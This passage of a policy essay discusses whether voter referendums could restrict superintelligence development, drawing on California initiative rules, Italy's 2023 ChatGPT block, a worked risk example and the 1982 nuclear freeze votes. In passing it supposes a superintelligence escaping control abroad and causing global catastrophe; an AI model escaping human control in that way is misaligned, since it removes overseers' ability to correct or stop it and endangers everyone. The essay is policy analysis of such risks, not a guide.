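California protects initiatives more strongly, because legislators usually need voters' consent to change one. Sponsors can set their own conditions for amendments. App companies wrote into Proposition 22 that the legislature could amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. A similar clause would make a ban on an irreversible technology harder for a lobbying campaign to remove. But an AI company could also use one to protect weak rules long after the evidence had changed. A safer design would make it difficult to permit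 an irreversible release and easy to tighten the rules on systems already in use.

### Systems run from elsewhere

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI changed its privacy practices. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half during the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians began using tools that hide their location.

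The order changed OpenAI's behaviour because the company wanted to keep its Italian customers. It was less effective at stopping Italians from using ChatGPT. A ban would be even less effective against a model released for download, because users could run it on their own computers without contacting the developer.

Even a perfect block would not protect a country from a superintelligence that escaped control abroad. A vote might still reduce the danger if the developer was based in the country holding the vote or depended on its chips, electricity or customers. American and Chinese voters would therefore have more influence over superintelligence than voters almost anywhere else, if their governments allowed them to use that influence.

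### Developers in other countries

Suppose two countries each have one developer able to build superintelligence. The more careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe if it launches, and the other has a 10% chance. If both launch and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%. A vote that stopped the careful developer would reduce this to 10%, so voters in its country would still face more than two thirds of the original risk.

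Refusing could also make things worse. Suppose the careful developer is ahead, and a successful launch would let it prevent the other from launching. The risk would then be 5% without the ban and 10% with it. Some AI companies make roughly this argument for staying at the frontier. It holds only if the careful developer is as careful as it believes, stays ahead, and has a right to stop everyone else. Its rivals may make the same argument about themselves.

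If rivals depend on the leading country, a ban there might slow them too, because a developer that stops no longer publishes methods for others to copy or puts pressure on them to move faster. Voters could not know in advance whether a ban would have this effect, so many might prefer a proposal under which their country would stop only if the others did.

### The nuclear freeze votes of 1982

Americans once voted on a proposal of that kind. In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. Supporters of this "freeze" first won votes in New England town meetings, then put it to voters in larger jurisdictions.

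Wisconsin voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze by about three to one in September 1982. In November, voters in eight more states approved it and Arizona's rejected it. Support in those eight states ranged from about 52% in California to about 74% in Massachusetts. Including the cities and counties that also voted, roughly 60% of some 18 million voters supported the freeze. The votes could not bind the federal government. California's Proposition 12, for example, only required the governor to send the president and other federal officials a message urging them to propose the freeze to the Soviet Union.

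President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, arguing that it would preserve Soviet advantages. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it also approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze. Reagan won 49 states in 1984, including every state that had voted for the freeze. Many people evidently supported a freeze but did not care enough about it to change their vote for president.

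Historians disagree about how much the movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that public pressure pushed Reagan towards arms control. Others give more credit to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. The two men signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. Reagan had begun to speak more warmly about negotiations in January 1984, before Gorbachev took power, which gives Wittner's argument some support. But the approaching election and dangerously bad relations with Moscow could also explain that change. The referendums probably helped make arms control politically attractive, but it is hard to argue that they caused the treaty.

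### Promising to stop if others stop

The freeze avoided the main objection to refusing alone, because it required neither country to stop first. This also made it easier to support, since voters who would never have accepted one-sided disarmament could vote yes knowing that nothing would change unless the Soviet Union agreed. The results therefore did not show what Americans wanted if the Soviet Union refused. A conditional vote on AI would also fail to show what voters wanted if other countries refused, and the government could claim a mandate to continue as soon as negotiations failed.

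Two conditional promises can also fail to end a race. Suppose Americans vote to stop building superintelligence once China stops, and China promises to stop once the United States does. Both countries can then keep building without breaking their promises, because each is waiting for the other. They would need to agree on a date for both to stop and on who would check that they had.

Checking may be harder for AI than it was for missiles. In the 1980s, governments could use satellite images to count missile silos, but not warheads in storage. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or running a bank's systems. Inspectors would need access to the site or to records from its chips, and a government might refuse if the same computers did military work.

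A condition can also be too strict. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty has never entered into force. The countries that had tested most still stopped for decades, partly because each could see whether the others were testing. For AI, a ballot could name only the countries with leading developers, set a deadline for their agreement, and state the policy that would apply if they refused. The list would need revision as other countries caught up.
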